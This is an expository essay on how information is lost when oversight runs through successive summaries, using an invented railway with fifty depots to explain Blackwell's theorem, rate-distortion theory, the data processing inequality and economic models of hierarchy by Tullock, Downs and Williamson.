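# What is lost when oversight runs through layers of summaries

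## What a chain of summaries is and what its reader sees

A chain of summaries is a sequence of reports in which each writer after the first works from the previous report, not from the events themselves. Most oversight of large organisations runs through such chains. Ward staff write up an accident, a hospital's risk office files the report, a national body counts the reports, and a minister reads a sentence about the count. Railways, intelligence services and companies that run many AI agents at once have similar chains. The people at the top base their decisions on summaries that always leave something out, and they usually cannot tell from the summary alone what is missing.

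A chain of summaries is necessary when there are too many records for one person to read. Staff and others entered 855,535 patient safety events in England's national database between October and December 2025, according to NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)*. A reader who spent one minute on each record, eight hours a day, would need about 1,780 working days to read them all. The database is itself one step removed from the ward. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* describes the national data as mainly a secondary use of what staff enter into local risk-management systems.

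The economist Oliver Williamson gave the general argument in 1967, and *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes it at length. When an organisation grows, an executive whose working day is already full can learn about the new units only by giving up detail about the old ones. If the growth also adds a level of management between her and the work, the information that reaches her has been retold one more time. The argument assumes that her day was already full, which seems safe for most people who run hospitals or railways. Williamson expected the loss even where nobody is dishonest and subordinates want exactly what their superior wants.

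### A model in place of the system

Kenneth Boulding, another economist, put the consequence more harshly in a 1966 lecture. He claimed that almost all organisational structures tend to give the decision-maker false images, and that in large and authoritarian ones the people at the top may well be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Williamson built his argument on that remark. "Imaginary" is too strong for most cases, though, because a figure such as the defect rate a board reads comes from inspections of real wheels. The board has a model, a simplified stand-in that keeps some features of the system and drops the rest.

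At least in software, people who work much closer to the system also have only a model of it. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Human cognitive work happens above the line* (2019) sets out a scheme that ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, credits to the safety researcher Richard Cook. The code, the data and the tools for testing and deploying them sit below a "line of representation", and the people are above it. Nobody above the line sees code run. Engineers look at screens that show a small part of what is going on below, and they act on the system through the same screens. Each engineer builds a mental model from what the screens display, and no two models match.

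The engineer and the board member both work from a model, but the engineer can test it. An engineer who distrusts one screen can open another, or change a setting and watch what happens. A board member gets a single page, which other people chose and wrote, and has no way to test it. The scheme fits software better than it fits some other trades, because a wheel inspector can touch the wheel. In a railway, the model begins with the inspector's note, and everyone who reads only the paperwork is above the line.

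### Locke's copies and Korzybski's map

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690) cites a rule of the English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses to it. Locke thought the same principle applied to all testimony. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, an equally credible man who repeats him gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second gives weaker proof still, because "each remove weakens the force of the proof". Locke held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", and he was arguing against people who believe an opinion more firmly the older it gets and the more often others have repeated it.

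When four offices in turn repeat a figure from one inspection, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that inspection. Four separate inspections of the same wheel would add evidence, and Locke accepted that the number of witnesses counts. He also thought second-hand accounts were worth keeping. History, he wrote, "is all the light we have in many cases", and he wished there were more old records and that they were less corrupted.

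But Locke was asking how far to believe a statement that has come down to us. A copy of a copy can be missing a page even if every line in it is accurate, and his rule doesn't help with statements that were lost.

A map is the familiar image for what a description leaves out. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States, used it in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1931 and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a critical essay of 2026, reprints both passages. Korzybski's example was a map that puts Dresden west of Paris, when the true order from west to east is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A traveller who trusts it will waste effort, and in an emergency may come to harm. Korzybski then gives the well-known line that a map is not the territory, but few people quote its second half: "if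 correct, it has a similar structure to the territory". He added that this similarity is what makes a map useful. The second half is the better guide for judging a summary, because it gives the reader something to check, namely which relations in the system the summary preserves.

Korzybski is also credited with saying that a map does not represent all of a territory and that one can make maps of maps. Mapping as Process traces the usual wording of both sayings to a popular book by S. I. Hayakawa, *Language in Action* (1939). Korzybski did write of a "map of the map", but he took it from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who illustrated infinity with a perfect map of England, drawn on English ground, that would have to include a picture of itself, and that picture another, without end. Hayakawa's version is much more relevant to reports than Royce's puzzle. He wrote that people can go on making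 maps of maps indefinitely, "with or without relationship to a territory", which describes a chain of summaries and how one can go wrong.

Korzybski still deserves part of the credit. Canvas' *Reading*, a course text on abstraction, quotes a later page of *Science and Sanity* where he treats the object as an abstraction from the event, and the label as a further abstraction from both. He also built a teaching model of these levels, the "structural differential". *Semiotic Aspect of Korzybski's General Semantics* explains that people reach the higher levels by selecting, summarising and generalising, and that many features are lost in the process. *Mapping as Process* finds the map metaphor confused, because Korzybski applied it sometimes to language as a whole and sometimes to particular statements. That confusion matters little here, because a report is a particular statement about a particular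 thing, and one can ask the same questions of it as of a map.

### A railway with fifty depots

An invented railway will help define the terms. It has 50 depots, and each inspects 200 wheelsets a week, for a total of 10,000. A wheelset is two wheels and the axle that joins them. Of the 10,000 wheelsets, 100 are defective, and 20 of those are at a single depot. These figures are made up, but their scale is plausible. *Rail infrastructure and assets* (2026), from the British rail regulator ORR, lists 15,419 passenger vehicles registered in operation in Great Britain on 31 March 2026. At the usual four wheelsets per vehicle, that is more than 60,000 wheelsets.

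The inspector writes a note on each wheelset. Four rewritings separate that note from the board.

| Document | What it holds | What remains of the bad depot |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's note | One wheelset, with measurements and remarks | Each of the 20 defects, described |
| Depot sheet (first rewriting) | Wheelsets inspected and defects found at one depot | 20 defects in 200 |
| Regional table (second) | One row of figures for each depot | 20 defects in 200, in one row among others |
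| Head-office dashboard (third) | One defect rate for each region | A share in its region's rate |
| Board page (fourth) | One defect rate for the railway, set against a target | A share in the national rate |

The board page reads "defect rate 1%, on target". The target is 1%, and everything in that line is true. But the defect rate is 10% at the bad depot and about 0.8% across the other 49 (80 defects in 9,800 wheelsets), so a wheelset at the bad depot is about twelve times as likely to be defective as one elsewhere. A railway with exactly two defects at every depot would have no bad depot but would produce the same board page, so nobody could tell the two railways apart from the page alone.

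Five terms describe what happens on the way up.

- A *layer* is one step at which a person, a form or a machine rewrites what it received. The clerk who turns 200 notes into one depot sheet is a layer.
- The *raw record* is the first written or measured trace of an event, before anyone has summarised it. Here it is the inspector's note.
- An *omission* is a fact that was in a layer's input and is absent from its output. The note has "third one this month off the same lathe", and the depot sheet has no trace of the lathe.
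- *Aggregation* replaces many separate values by one. The railway's 1% stands in for 50 depot rates.
- A *distortion* is a statement in the output that the input does not support. The depot sheet gives "normal wear" as the cause of a defect for which the inspector gave no cause.

The raw record contains only what the inspector noticed about the wheel. If the inspector overlooks a crack, it will be missing from the record and from every summary in the chain, however carefully those summaries are written.

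Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn sort the changes that messages undergo inside organisations into omission, addition and change of content. Additions and changes of content count as distortion, as defined above, when the input doesn't support them. Aggregation is not on their list, but it needs its own name because it causes omissions that no one decided to make. The figure for the bad depot is in the regional table but not on the dashboard, because the analyst correctly summed the depots' figures. In Korzybski's terms, the 1% figure preserves the relation between all defects and all wheelsets but loses every relation between one depot and another.

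### What the reader knows about the gap

How a reader can respond to a missing fact depends on what she knows about the gap. If the board page had a footnote saying "Depot 31 sent no figures this week," the directors would know which figures were missing and could ring the depot for them. Some known gaps are harmless. Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician who used the map image in the same year as *Science and Sanity*, pointed out that no map charts every pebble. Drivers know that maps leave out such details, so they watch the road.

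More often the reader knows only that something may be missing. Locke wrote that in matters of probability we cannot always be sure that there is no evidence "behind, and yet unseen" which would outweigh what we have. NHS England deliberately raises this possibility in *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)*. It warns that a low rate of recorded events at a hospital may come from under-recording and need not mean that the hospital is safe, and that a high rate may come from a more open culture. Likewise, the railway's bad depot may only appear bad because it has the one inspector who looks hard. The NHS warning is honest and better than none, but it applies equally to every hospital in the table, so it gives the reader a reason to check without showing her where. Because she does not know what fact is missing, she cannot ask for it directly, but she can sample the records or ask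 someone an open question.

Finally, the reader may not suspect that anything is missing. In Bell's example, a careless cartographer forgets to mark a precipice that crosses the highway. A driver at night assumes the road continues between the points on the map, as every map user does, and goes over the edge. The dangerous road looks exactly like a safe one on the map. Most readers of "defect rate 1%, on target" are in the driver's position. The line has no blank or asterisk, and it answers the question a board would probably have asked, so nothing prompts the board to ask another.

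These conditions depend on the reader as well as the page. A director who once ran a depot may look at 1% and wonder how much the depots vary, while a newcomer from banking sees a target met. The conditions also change from layer to layer. The analyst who works out the regional rates for the dashboard can see the row with 20 defects, so she knows what the rates omit. If she adds a note that one depot's rate is 10%, the colleague who writes the board page from the dashboard can pass it on. Without the note, he has only a handful of regional rates and can at most suspect that they leave something out. The directors then receive a single number from him, with no sign that the row existed.

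## What the decision at the top needs from a summary

Whether the missing row matters depends on what the directors have to decide. If they are ordering replacement wheelsets for the whole railway, it doesn't matter, because they need about 100 wherever the defects are and can work that out from the rate on the board page. If they are deciding whether to send engineers to a depot, the page doesn't help, because it doesn't show where the defects are, and the omission may lead to a serious mistake. Anyone who designs or judges a summary should therefore begin by writing down the decisions it must serve, including the reader's options and the consequences of choosing wrongly.

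### States that share a page

Every summary sorts the possible states of the world into groups. Two states belong to the same group if they would produce the same page, so a reader who has only the page cannot tell them apart. Mathematicians call this division a partition because each state falls into exactly one group. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to divide 100 defects among 50 depots, even counting only how many each depot has, and all of them fall into one group because they produce the same board page. Rounding makes the group larger, because a rate rounded to a whole per cent is 1% for both 60 and 140 defects.

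The regional table divides the states more finely, because it separates a railway with one bad depot from one with none. It still groups together all the ways 20 defects can fall among a depot's 200 wheelsets. This grouping does no harm if the decision is where to send a team. A summary is sufficient for a decision, meaning it leads to as good a decision as the full record would, if the same option is best in every state within each group.

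A summary that must answer later questions exactly has a minimum length, which Alpay and Alpay (2026) work out for the personal archives of AI systems in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. They group the possible histories by the answers that later questions require. If there are N groups, an exact summary needs log₂ N bits, rounded up, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With fewer bits, two histories from different groups would have the same summary, and a reader could not answer correctly for both. This many bits is enough because the summary can be the group's number, which determines the answers.

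How many bits the railway's summary needs depends on the questions it has to answer. Six bits are enough for "which depot, if any, should get the team?", which has 51 possible answers. "Which depots are above 5%?" takes 50 bits if any combination can occur. If someone might later pick any single wheelset to ask about, the summary needs 10,000 bits.

### What the missing row costs

Suppose the defects are spread evenly in nine weeks out of ten. In the other week, one depot has 20 of them, and each depot is equally likely to be that one. Sending a team costs £10,000 and fixes the problem at a bad depot. A bad depot that nobody visits costs £200,000 in delays and repairs. The table gives the cost of each choice in thousands of pounds. The railway and the figures are invented.

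| Choice | Defects spread evenly | 20 defects at one depot |
|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 200 |
| Send a team to one depot | 10 | 10 if it is the right depot, 210 if not |
| Send a team to all 50 depots | 500 | 500 |

With only the board page, the directors' best choice is to send nobody, which costs £20,000 a week on average. Sending a team to a guessed depot would cost £29,600 on average, because the guess would be wrong 49 times out of 50. With the regional table, they send nobody in an ordinary week and one team in a bad week, which costs £1,000 a week on average. The directors therefore lose £19,000 a week on this decision by reading the board page instead of the table, but they lose nothing on the order of replacement wheelsets.

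Suppose the board page showed a flag whenever one depot was far above the rest, but didn't name the depot. In a flagged week the directors could send nobody and lose £200,000, guess which depot to visit and lose £206,000 on average, or visit every depot for £500,000. They would still send nobody, so the flag would save them nothing unless they could also find out which depot it referred to.

### Sufficient statistics

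In statistics, "sufficient" has a more general meaning that isn't tied to one decision. A statistic is any quantity calculated from data. It is sufficient for an unknown parameter if the rest of the data give no further evidence about the parameter once you know the statistic. In symbols, T(X) is sufficient for θ when P(X | T(X), θ) = P(X | T(X)) for every θ.

A summary can contain everything the data show about a quantity under a model of the system, yet be useless for finding out that the model is wrong. If every wheelset on the railway has the same chance p of a defect, independently of the others, the total number of defects is sufficient for p. Given 100 defects in 10,000 wheelsets, every arrangement of them is equally likely whatever p is, so the arrangement adds no information about p. If the depots were all alike, the board page would therefore contain everything the inspectors had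 found out about the defect rate. The directors would want to check whether the depots are alike, but they cannot do so from the total. A reader of the regional table could reject that assumption at once, because chance alone would put 20 defects at one depot less than once in a billion weeks.

### Blackwell's theorem on garbling

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. His answer depends on garbling, which means rewriting a report, by a fixed rule or at random, without using any new evidence.

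A numerical example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture on computational economics, fits a depot well. Say that an inspector grades each lathe red, amber or green, with these probabilities:

| State of the lathe | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The dashboard has only two colours, so a clerk tosses a coin for each amber and enters red or green. A faulty lathe appears as red with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and a sound one with probability 0.25. If μ is the inspector's table and Q is the clerk's rule (red and green stay the same, and amber becomes red or green with probability ½ each), the dashboard's table is the matrix product ν = μQ. The clerk applies the same Q whatever the true state of the lathe, because she knows only its grade.

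Suppose half of all lathes are faulty. When the inspector grades a lathe red, the chance of a fault is 6/7, about 86%, but when the dashboard shows red, it is only 75%. Suppose also that stopping a faulty lathe gains 1, stopping a sound one loses 4, and leaving a lathe alone gains nothing. Stopping a lathe is then worthwhile only if a fault is more than 80% likely. A manager who sees the inspector's grades stops the red lathes and gains 0.1 per lathe on average. A manager who sees only the dashboard should never stop a lathe, and so gains nothing from it. If stopping a sound lathe loses only 1, both managers gain 0.25 per lathe on average, so the coin does no harm.

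Blackwell's theorem covers every such case. Let V(μ) be the best average payoff a decision-maker can reach with report μ. Then V(μ) ≥ V(ν) for all prior beliefs, all options and all payoffs if and only if ν = μQ for some garbling Q. The "if" part means that a garbled report is never worth more than the original, for any decision. This is because whoever holds the original can apply Q herself, randomizing if necessary, and then do whatever the reader of the garbled report would do.

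The converse, that ν is worth more for some decision if it is not a garbling of μ, is harder to prove. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove it by constructing a decision and prior beliefs that favour ν. In 1951 Blackwell had proved the converse only for problems with two possible states, and wrote that the general case was unknown. Sherman and Stein then proved it for reports with finitely many possible values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

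Every layer that adds no evidence of its own is a garbling, so by Blackwell's theorem the board page cannot be more useful than the regional table for any decision. The theorem does not apply to a clerk who adds what she knows about the lathe, because that is new evidence. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) points out that an operator can always reduce a rich monitoring log to a poor one, but may be unable to use the poor log to carry out a policy that relies on the rich one.

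The converse matters more to someone choosing between two designs. If one page gives defect rates by region and another gives them by lathe model, in general nobody could calculate either page from the other. Each page is therefore better for some decision, and no measure of quality can rank the two for every decision.

### More bits, worse decisions

Mutual information is the usual measure of how much information each of the two pages contains. It is how much, in bits, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Garbling a report can never increase it, by a result called the data processing inequality. But when neither report is a garbling of the other, the one with more mutual information can be worse for the decision.

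*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, restated here for a railway. A depot is sound with probability 3/8, has a worn lathe with probability 3/8 and has an untrained fitter with probability 1/4. A manager can send a machinist, who gains 1 if the lathe is worn, or a trainer, who gains 1 if the fitter is untrained. At a sound depot, neither gains anything. The manager can have either report A or report B. Each report is a single light that is on half the time.

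| Light | Sound | Worn lathe | Untrained fitter | Whom to send | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Machinist | 1/2 |
| A on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Trainer | 1/2 |
| B off | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | Machinist | 1/4 |
| B on | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | 1/2 |

Report B carries about 0.66 bits of information on the depot's state and report A only about 0.31, but the manager gains more on average with A (1/2) than with B (3/8). Much of B's extra information helps show that a depot is sound, and no action at a sound depot brings the manager any gain.

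Blackwell's argument also assumes a reader who can effortlessly ignore whatever she does not need. A board with 10,000 inspectors' notes in front of it cannot do that. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, tested the effect with language models by having a larger model with a broad view send a short message to a smaller one that had to act. On ContextBench, a test of finding the right context in code, the smaller model picked the right target and action in 63.3% of steps on its own. The figure fell to 29.4% when it was given the larger model's whole context, and rose to 77.5% when it was given a short message. But on ToolSandbox, a test of using software tools, the figures were 88.9% alone, 90.3% with the whole context and 65.3% with the message, though on only 72 steps.

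Xie and colleagues also prove that a short message can contain everything the decision requires and still fail because the reader cannot use its form. For some tasks and some readers, the full record leads to no errors, while such a message leads to errors almost half the time. They constructed this case for the proof, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. But a board that cannot read a logarithmic chart is in the same position, so a list of decisions should name who will make them.

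### Rate-distortion theory and the report "none"

Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of work on data compression, describes how short a summary can be for a given amount of error. The rate is the number of bits per item, and the distortion is the average error under a measure that the designer chooses. Distortion in this sense is broader than in the earlier use because it includes omissions as well as unsupported statements, so "error" refers to it here. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between record and summary that keeps the average error at or below D. Over long records, no code can stay within that error limit at a lower rate.

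For yes-or-no items there is a simple formula. If a share p of the items is defective, with p at most one half, and every wrong answer counts the same, then R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D below p, and zero from there on. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, the average uncertainty about one item in bits. With 1% defective, and treating defects as independent, the formula gives:

| Wrong answers allowed | Bits per item | Bits for 10,000 wheelsets |
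|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 808 |
| 0.5% | 0.035 | 354 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a report that just says "none". It is right about 99% of wheelsets but carries zero bits of information, since the office could print it without inspecting anything. A full list of the exceptions needs only about 0.08 bits per wheelset, so all 100 defects fit in roughly a hundred typed characters. If reports were scored by accuracy, giving the board this list instead would improve the score by only one percentage point.

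Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, apply rate-distortion theory to written summaries and prove a lower bound on length for any chosen level of error. They also prove the general form of the "none" result, that the required rate is zero once the permitted error is as large as that of the best constant summary. They leave open how to measure the error. In their experiments they use the squared distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts. This makes the calculation possible, but nothing in the definition of that distance makes a missed crack count as a larger error than a missed adjective.

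An accuracy score that weights all errors equally hides clusters as well as rare items. A list that omitted all 20 defects at the bad depot but got the other 80 right would still be 99.8% accurate. The directors would send nobody, and the railway would pay the full £200,000.

The theory allows any error measure, so the designer can take one from the cost table. The error of a page is then the cost of the choice the directors make from it, minus the cost of the choice they would make from the full record. By this measure, the board page has an average error of £19,000 a week. To reduce that to zero, a page has to show whether there is a bad depot and, if so, which one. With an efficient code over many weeks, this takes about 0.47 bits a week for "whether" and 0.56 for "which", about one bit in total. The accurate-looking list with 20 omissions uses hundreds of bits and doesn't reduce the loss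 at all.

Researchers who test machine summaries have begun to measure error in this way. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) compares the judgement a model forms from a financial text (bearish, neutral or bullish) with the one it forms from a summary, and counts how often the leading judgement changes. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) instead plots the share of questions left unanswered against the length of the summary. Both are better than a general similarity score, provided that the judgements or questions are those the reader will face, since a thousand easy questions about the sound depots would produce the 99.8% figure again.

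### Putting weights on meanings

The harm an error would do is hard to state for a reader who wants to understand a situation and has no single choice to make. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (Graves, Ning and Basu, 2019) proposes a semantic-loss model that puts weights on meanings instead. In the model, a report is a list of yes-or-no items, and a summary shows a fixed number of them. The paper's example is a weather report with ticks for high winds, heavy rain, low visibility, a high UV index and a typhoon. A good two-item summary is "typhoon, high UV index", because a typhoon already implies wind, rain and poor visibility but not strong sun.

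The model has three steps. A reader who sees summary y considers every full report x that is compatible with it, in proportion to how common each is, and this gives her beliefs i_y. The designer then chooses meanings, each of which is a set W of reports that share some implication, such as "stay indoors", and sets a weight u(x, W) for how important it is that the reader grasps W when the true report is x. The loss is the weighted probability that the reader still gives to the meaning being false:

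loss = Σₓ p(x) Σ_W u(x, W) · (1 − i_y(W)), where y is the summary of x.

The model covers only summaries that select items, not averages, but the same calculation works for the average on the board page. Let W be the statement "one depot is far above the rest", with weight 10. The directors know that W is true one week in ten, and the page gives them no reason to revise that estimate. In a week when W is true, they still put 90% on its being false, so the loss is 10 × 0.9 = 9, compared with zero if they have the regional table.

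Unlike plain accuracy, the model gives no credit for repeating what the reader can infer, and it allows a rare event to count for more than a common one. But which summariser counts as best depends on the weights, and Graves and colleagues concede that any summariser is optimal under some set of weights. They leave the search for simple weights that work in practice to others. They also assume a reader who knows exactly how common each report is but nothing about how the summariser chooses. Real readers draw conclusions from what a summary omits. A director reading the board page may reasonably think that someone would have mentioned a depot at 10%, but she would be mistaken.

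### When the summary comes before the question

All these methods need a decision, a set of questions or a list of weights, but the summary is often written before any of these exist. For example, someone designs a form years before an accident shows that it needed another box. The result about N groups shows that better writing cannot solve this problem. Alpay and Alpay show that if a history contains n independent yes-or-no facts and a reader may later ask for any of them, an exact summary needs n bits, as many as the facts themselves.

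Narrowing the questions helps even when nobody can list them. *FOCUS* (2026) does this for AI agents that shorten their own working history. It defines the ideal short version as an approximate sufficient statistic for what the agent will do next, given the goal of its task. A board can write down its goals in the same way and ask what would make it change course on each. For the railway, that might produce one extra line with the name and rate of the worst depot. The line adds only a few bits and helps with both the order for wheelsets and the visit by engineers, though not with a question about lathes.

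Blackwell's theorem gives a reason to aggregate late. Head office can calculate a regional or national rate from the 50 depot rates, but it cannot recover the depot rates from the national rate. If there is space for only one breakdown, a designer who cannot foresee the decisions can compare the possible breakdowns on several plausible decisions and avoid one that would serve any of them very badly. The chosen breakdown may still serve the reader badly on a decision that nobody thought to include.

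The most general remedy is to let the reader go back to the record, because the n-bit limit applies only to a summary that has to stand alone. Suppose the directors can ring the regional offices and get the depot figures for £1,000. If they ring every week, their average cost is £2,000, against £20,000 with the board page alone. If the page also carries the flag that was worthless by itself, they need to ring only in bad weeks, and the average falls to £1,100. But the regional offices can name only the depot. The remark about the lathe is in the inspectors' notes, and if the depot discards those once the clerk has filled in the sheet, nobody can answer a later question about lathes.

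## How to calculate the loss over several layers

By the data processing inequality, no later report in a chain can restore information that an earlier one removed. Let X be the fact a reader cares about, such as whether a wheelset is defective. Let Y be one report and Z the next, and suppose that whoever wrote Z had only Y to work from. If I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

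The proof takes a few lines. What two reports together reveal about X equals what one of them reveals, plus whatever the other adds for a reader who already has the first. This holds whichever report the reader takes first:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The writer of Z saw only Y, so someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, and I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Therefore I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z). The last term can't be negative, which proves the inequality. That term is also the exact loss at that layer, because it measures how much more a reader of Z could learn about X by going back to Y.

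The same argument applies at every layer, so the information about X can only fall or stay the same along the chain, unless someone draws on another source. For example, if a clerk calls the inspector before filling in the sheet, her sheet may contain more information about X than the note did.

Under the inequality, a later report can still be more useful than an earlier one, since a short page may suit a busy board better than 10,000 notes. It can also have fewer errors. Suppose an inspector writes each yes-or-no finding three times and each copy has a separate 10% chance of being wrong. A clerk who goes by the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. She has reduced the error without adding information, since she worked out her answer from the three copies alone.

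It is also a statement about averages. In the earlier example of the lathes, half of which were faulty, a clerk tossed a coin to turn each amber grade into red or green. On average, the inspector's grades carry about 0.29 bits of information about a lathe's condition, and the clerk's colours carry about 0.19. But when the inspector grades a lathe amber and the coin turns it red, the chance of a fault is 50% given the inspector's grade, while the manager who sees red on the dashboard puts it at 75%. The manager is then more confident than the inspector, despite being further from the evidence.

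### A finding that each layer may flip

The inequality gives the direction of the loss but not its size. For the size, the simplest case is a single yes-or-no finding that each layer copies wrongly with probability 0.1, independently of the other layers. Let eₙ be the chance that the report is wrong after n layers. It is wrong after one more layer if it was wrong and the clerk copied it faithfully, or if it was right and she flipped it:

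eₙ₊₁ = 0.9eₙ + 0.1(1 − eₙ) = 0.1 + 0.8eₙ.

Subtracting each side from one half gives ½ − eₙ₊₁ = 0.8(½ − eₙ). The distance from a coin toss therefore shrinks by a fifth at every layer, and since e₀ = 0,

eₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

After four layers, the report is wrong about 30% of the time. The chance that at least one clerk made a mistake is higher, about 34%, because a second flip undoes the first. These accidental corrections help the reader little, since she can't tell which findings they affected.

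If yes and no are equally likely initially, the report carries 1 − H(eₙ) bits, where H is the entropy. The table compares this with two other kinds of mistake at the same rate. In a silent drop, such as leaving a defect off a list, the clerk turns one "yes" in ten into a "no" but never does the reverse. With a marked blank, she replaces one finding in ten with "missing", and later clerks copy the word.

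| Layers | Wrong findings, with flips | Bits left, with flips | Bits left, with silent drops | Bits left, with marked blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

After four layers, the chain that marks lost findings as "missing" has kept more than five times as much information as the chain that flips findings. Flips lose more because the reader can't tell which findings were flipped and has to doubt them all, whereas "missing" shows her which ones she lacks.

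The table assumes even odds, but rare findings lose a larger share of their information. On the railway, 1% of wheelsets are defective, so each finding initially carries only 0.081 bits. One layer of 10% flips leaves 0.025 bits, and four leave 0.005, about 6% of the original. After four layers, the paperwork lists about 2,990 of the 10,000 wheelsets as defective, but only about 70 of those really are. The false alarms come from the 9,900 sound wheelsets, whose findings could be flipped at any of the four layers.

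Real layers differ in quality, so each has its own flip rate. If the rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the final error e is given by 1 − 2e = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)…, and the order of the layers doesn't matter. Three careful clerks who each flip 1% of findings and one careless clerk who flips 25% give a final error of about 26%. Making the three careful clerks perfect would reduce it only to 25%, so in such a chain nearly all the benefit comes from finding and improving the worst layer.

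### Contraction coefficients

The strong form of the data processing inequality puts a ceiling on what a given layer can let through. It says that

I(X;Z) ≤ η · I(X;Y),

where η, the contraction coefficient, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on how the layer rewrites its input. It is the largest share of the incoming information that could survive the layer, whatever X is and however common each value of Y may be. For a layer that flips with probability p, η = (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 when p is 0.1.

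The layers' coefficients multiply, so four layers that each have a 10% chance of flipping the finding can pass on at most 0.64⁴, or about 17%, of the information in it. The true figure is 12% at even odds and 6% for the rare defects, so this limit is loose. But calculating it requires no assumption about how common defects are.

When a layer's η is hard to work out, the Dobrushin coefficient gives an upper bound that is easier to calculate. For each pair of possible inputs, find the absolute difference between the probabilities they give each output, add up these differences, and halve the total. The coefficient is the largest result across all pairs. For the flipping layer it is 0.8, because the layer outputs "yes" 90% of the time when the input is "yes" and 10% of the time when the input is "no".

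A coefficient below 1 always means that information has been lost, but information can also be lost when the coefficient is 1. If an analyst replaces 50 depot counts with their exact total, η = 1 because different totals always give different pages, yet the page no longer shows how the depots differ. The coefficient describes the information that survives best, which the reader may not care about.

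### Constant-fraction models of hierarchy

With marked blanks, each layer keeps exactly 90% of the information it receives. Several economists who studied hierarchies from the 1960s on assumed something similar for everything that passes between a boss and a subordinate. They were mostly thinking of orders passed down, but they applied the same reasoning to reports.

*Long Review*, an essay on Gordon Tullock's *Economic Hierarchies* (1992), quotes a worked example from the book. Forty people each perform ten acts a day. One becomes dictator and puts three people under himself, three under each of them, and three under each of those, which leaves 27 at the bottom to do the work. Tullock assumed that a quarter of the dictator's wishes are lost at each of the three steps. The share that survives is 0.75³, about 42% (Tullock gives 43%), so about 114 of the 270 acts at the bottom are what the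 dictator wanted. In a smaller hierarchy with nine people at the bottom, the share rises to 56%, but that is only about 50 of 90 acts.

The deeper hierarchy thus does more of what the dictator wants while following him less closely. Econlib, an economics website, describes the same trade-off for reports by experts, where a larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so in theory there is a best size. Tullock assumed the 25% for the sake of the arithmetic. *Long Review* also objects that Tullock treats all the other acts as irrelevant to the dictator, when some would be sabotage and others would be attempts to help that missed the point.

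In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a summary of his theory for economists, Anthony Downs (1964) claimed that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level rather than correcting themselves. He gave no percentages in this summary, but he claimed that the distortions make the picture at the top too optimistic and tilt it towards what the people there already believe and want.

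Flips have no consistent direction, whereas offices that want to look good all shift their reports the same way, and this changes the calculation. Suppose each of four offices cuts the number of defects it passes on by exactly 10%. The railway's 100 defects reach the board as about 66, which misleads any director who doesn't know about the cuts. But a director who knows about them can divide by 0.9⁴ to recover the true number, so apart from rounding, the chain has lost no information. If each office instead cuts by an unpredictable amount between 0 and 20%, 100 defects may arrive as any number from 41 to 100, and even a director who knows about the practice can't recover the true number.

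Williamson developed the constant-fraction idea furthest. In the 1967 paper that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reconstruct, he defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. An organisation with n levels has n − 1 steps, so if α is the same at every step, the lowest level satisfies αⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. The fractions can also be multiplied when they differ between steps. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, 90% of instructions survive one step and 95% of those survive the next, leaving 85.5%.

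From this Williamson derived a limit to the size of firms. Each manager has s subordinates, so there are sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. If each would produce one unit under perfect control, output is (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. Let P be the price of a unit, r the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, w₀ the wage of a production worker, and β the ratio between the pay at one level and the pay at the level below. Net revenue is then approximately

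(P − r)(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β).

A further level multiplies the wage bill by s but multiplies output only by αs, so wages eventually overtake revenue. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the most profitable number of levels:

αⁿ⁻¹ = [w₀/(P − r)] · [s/(s − β)] · [ln s/ln(αs)].

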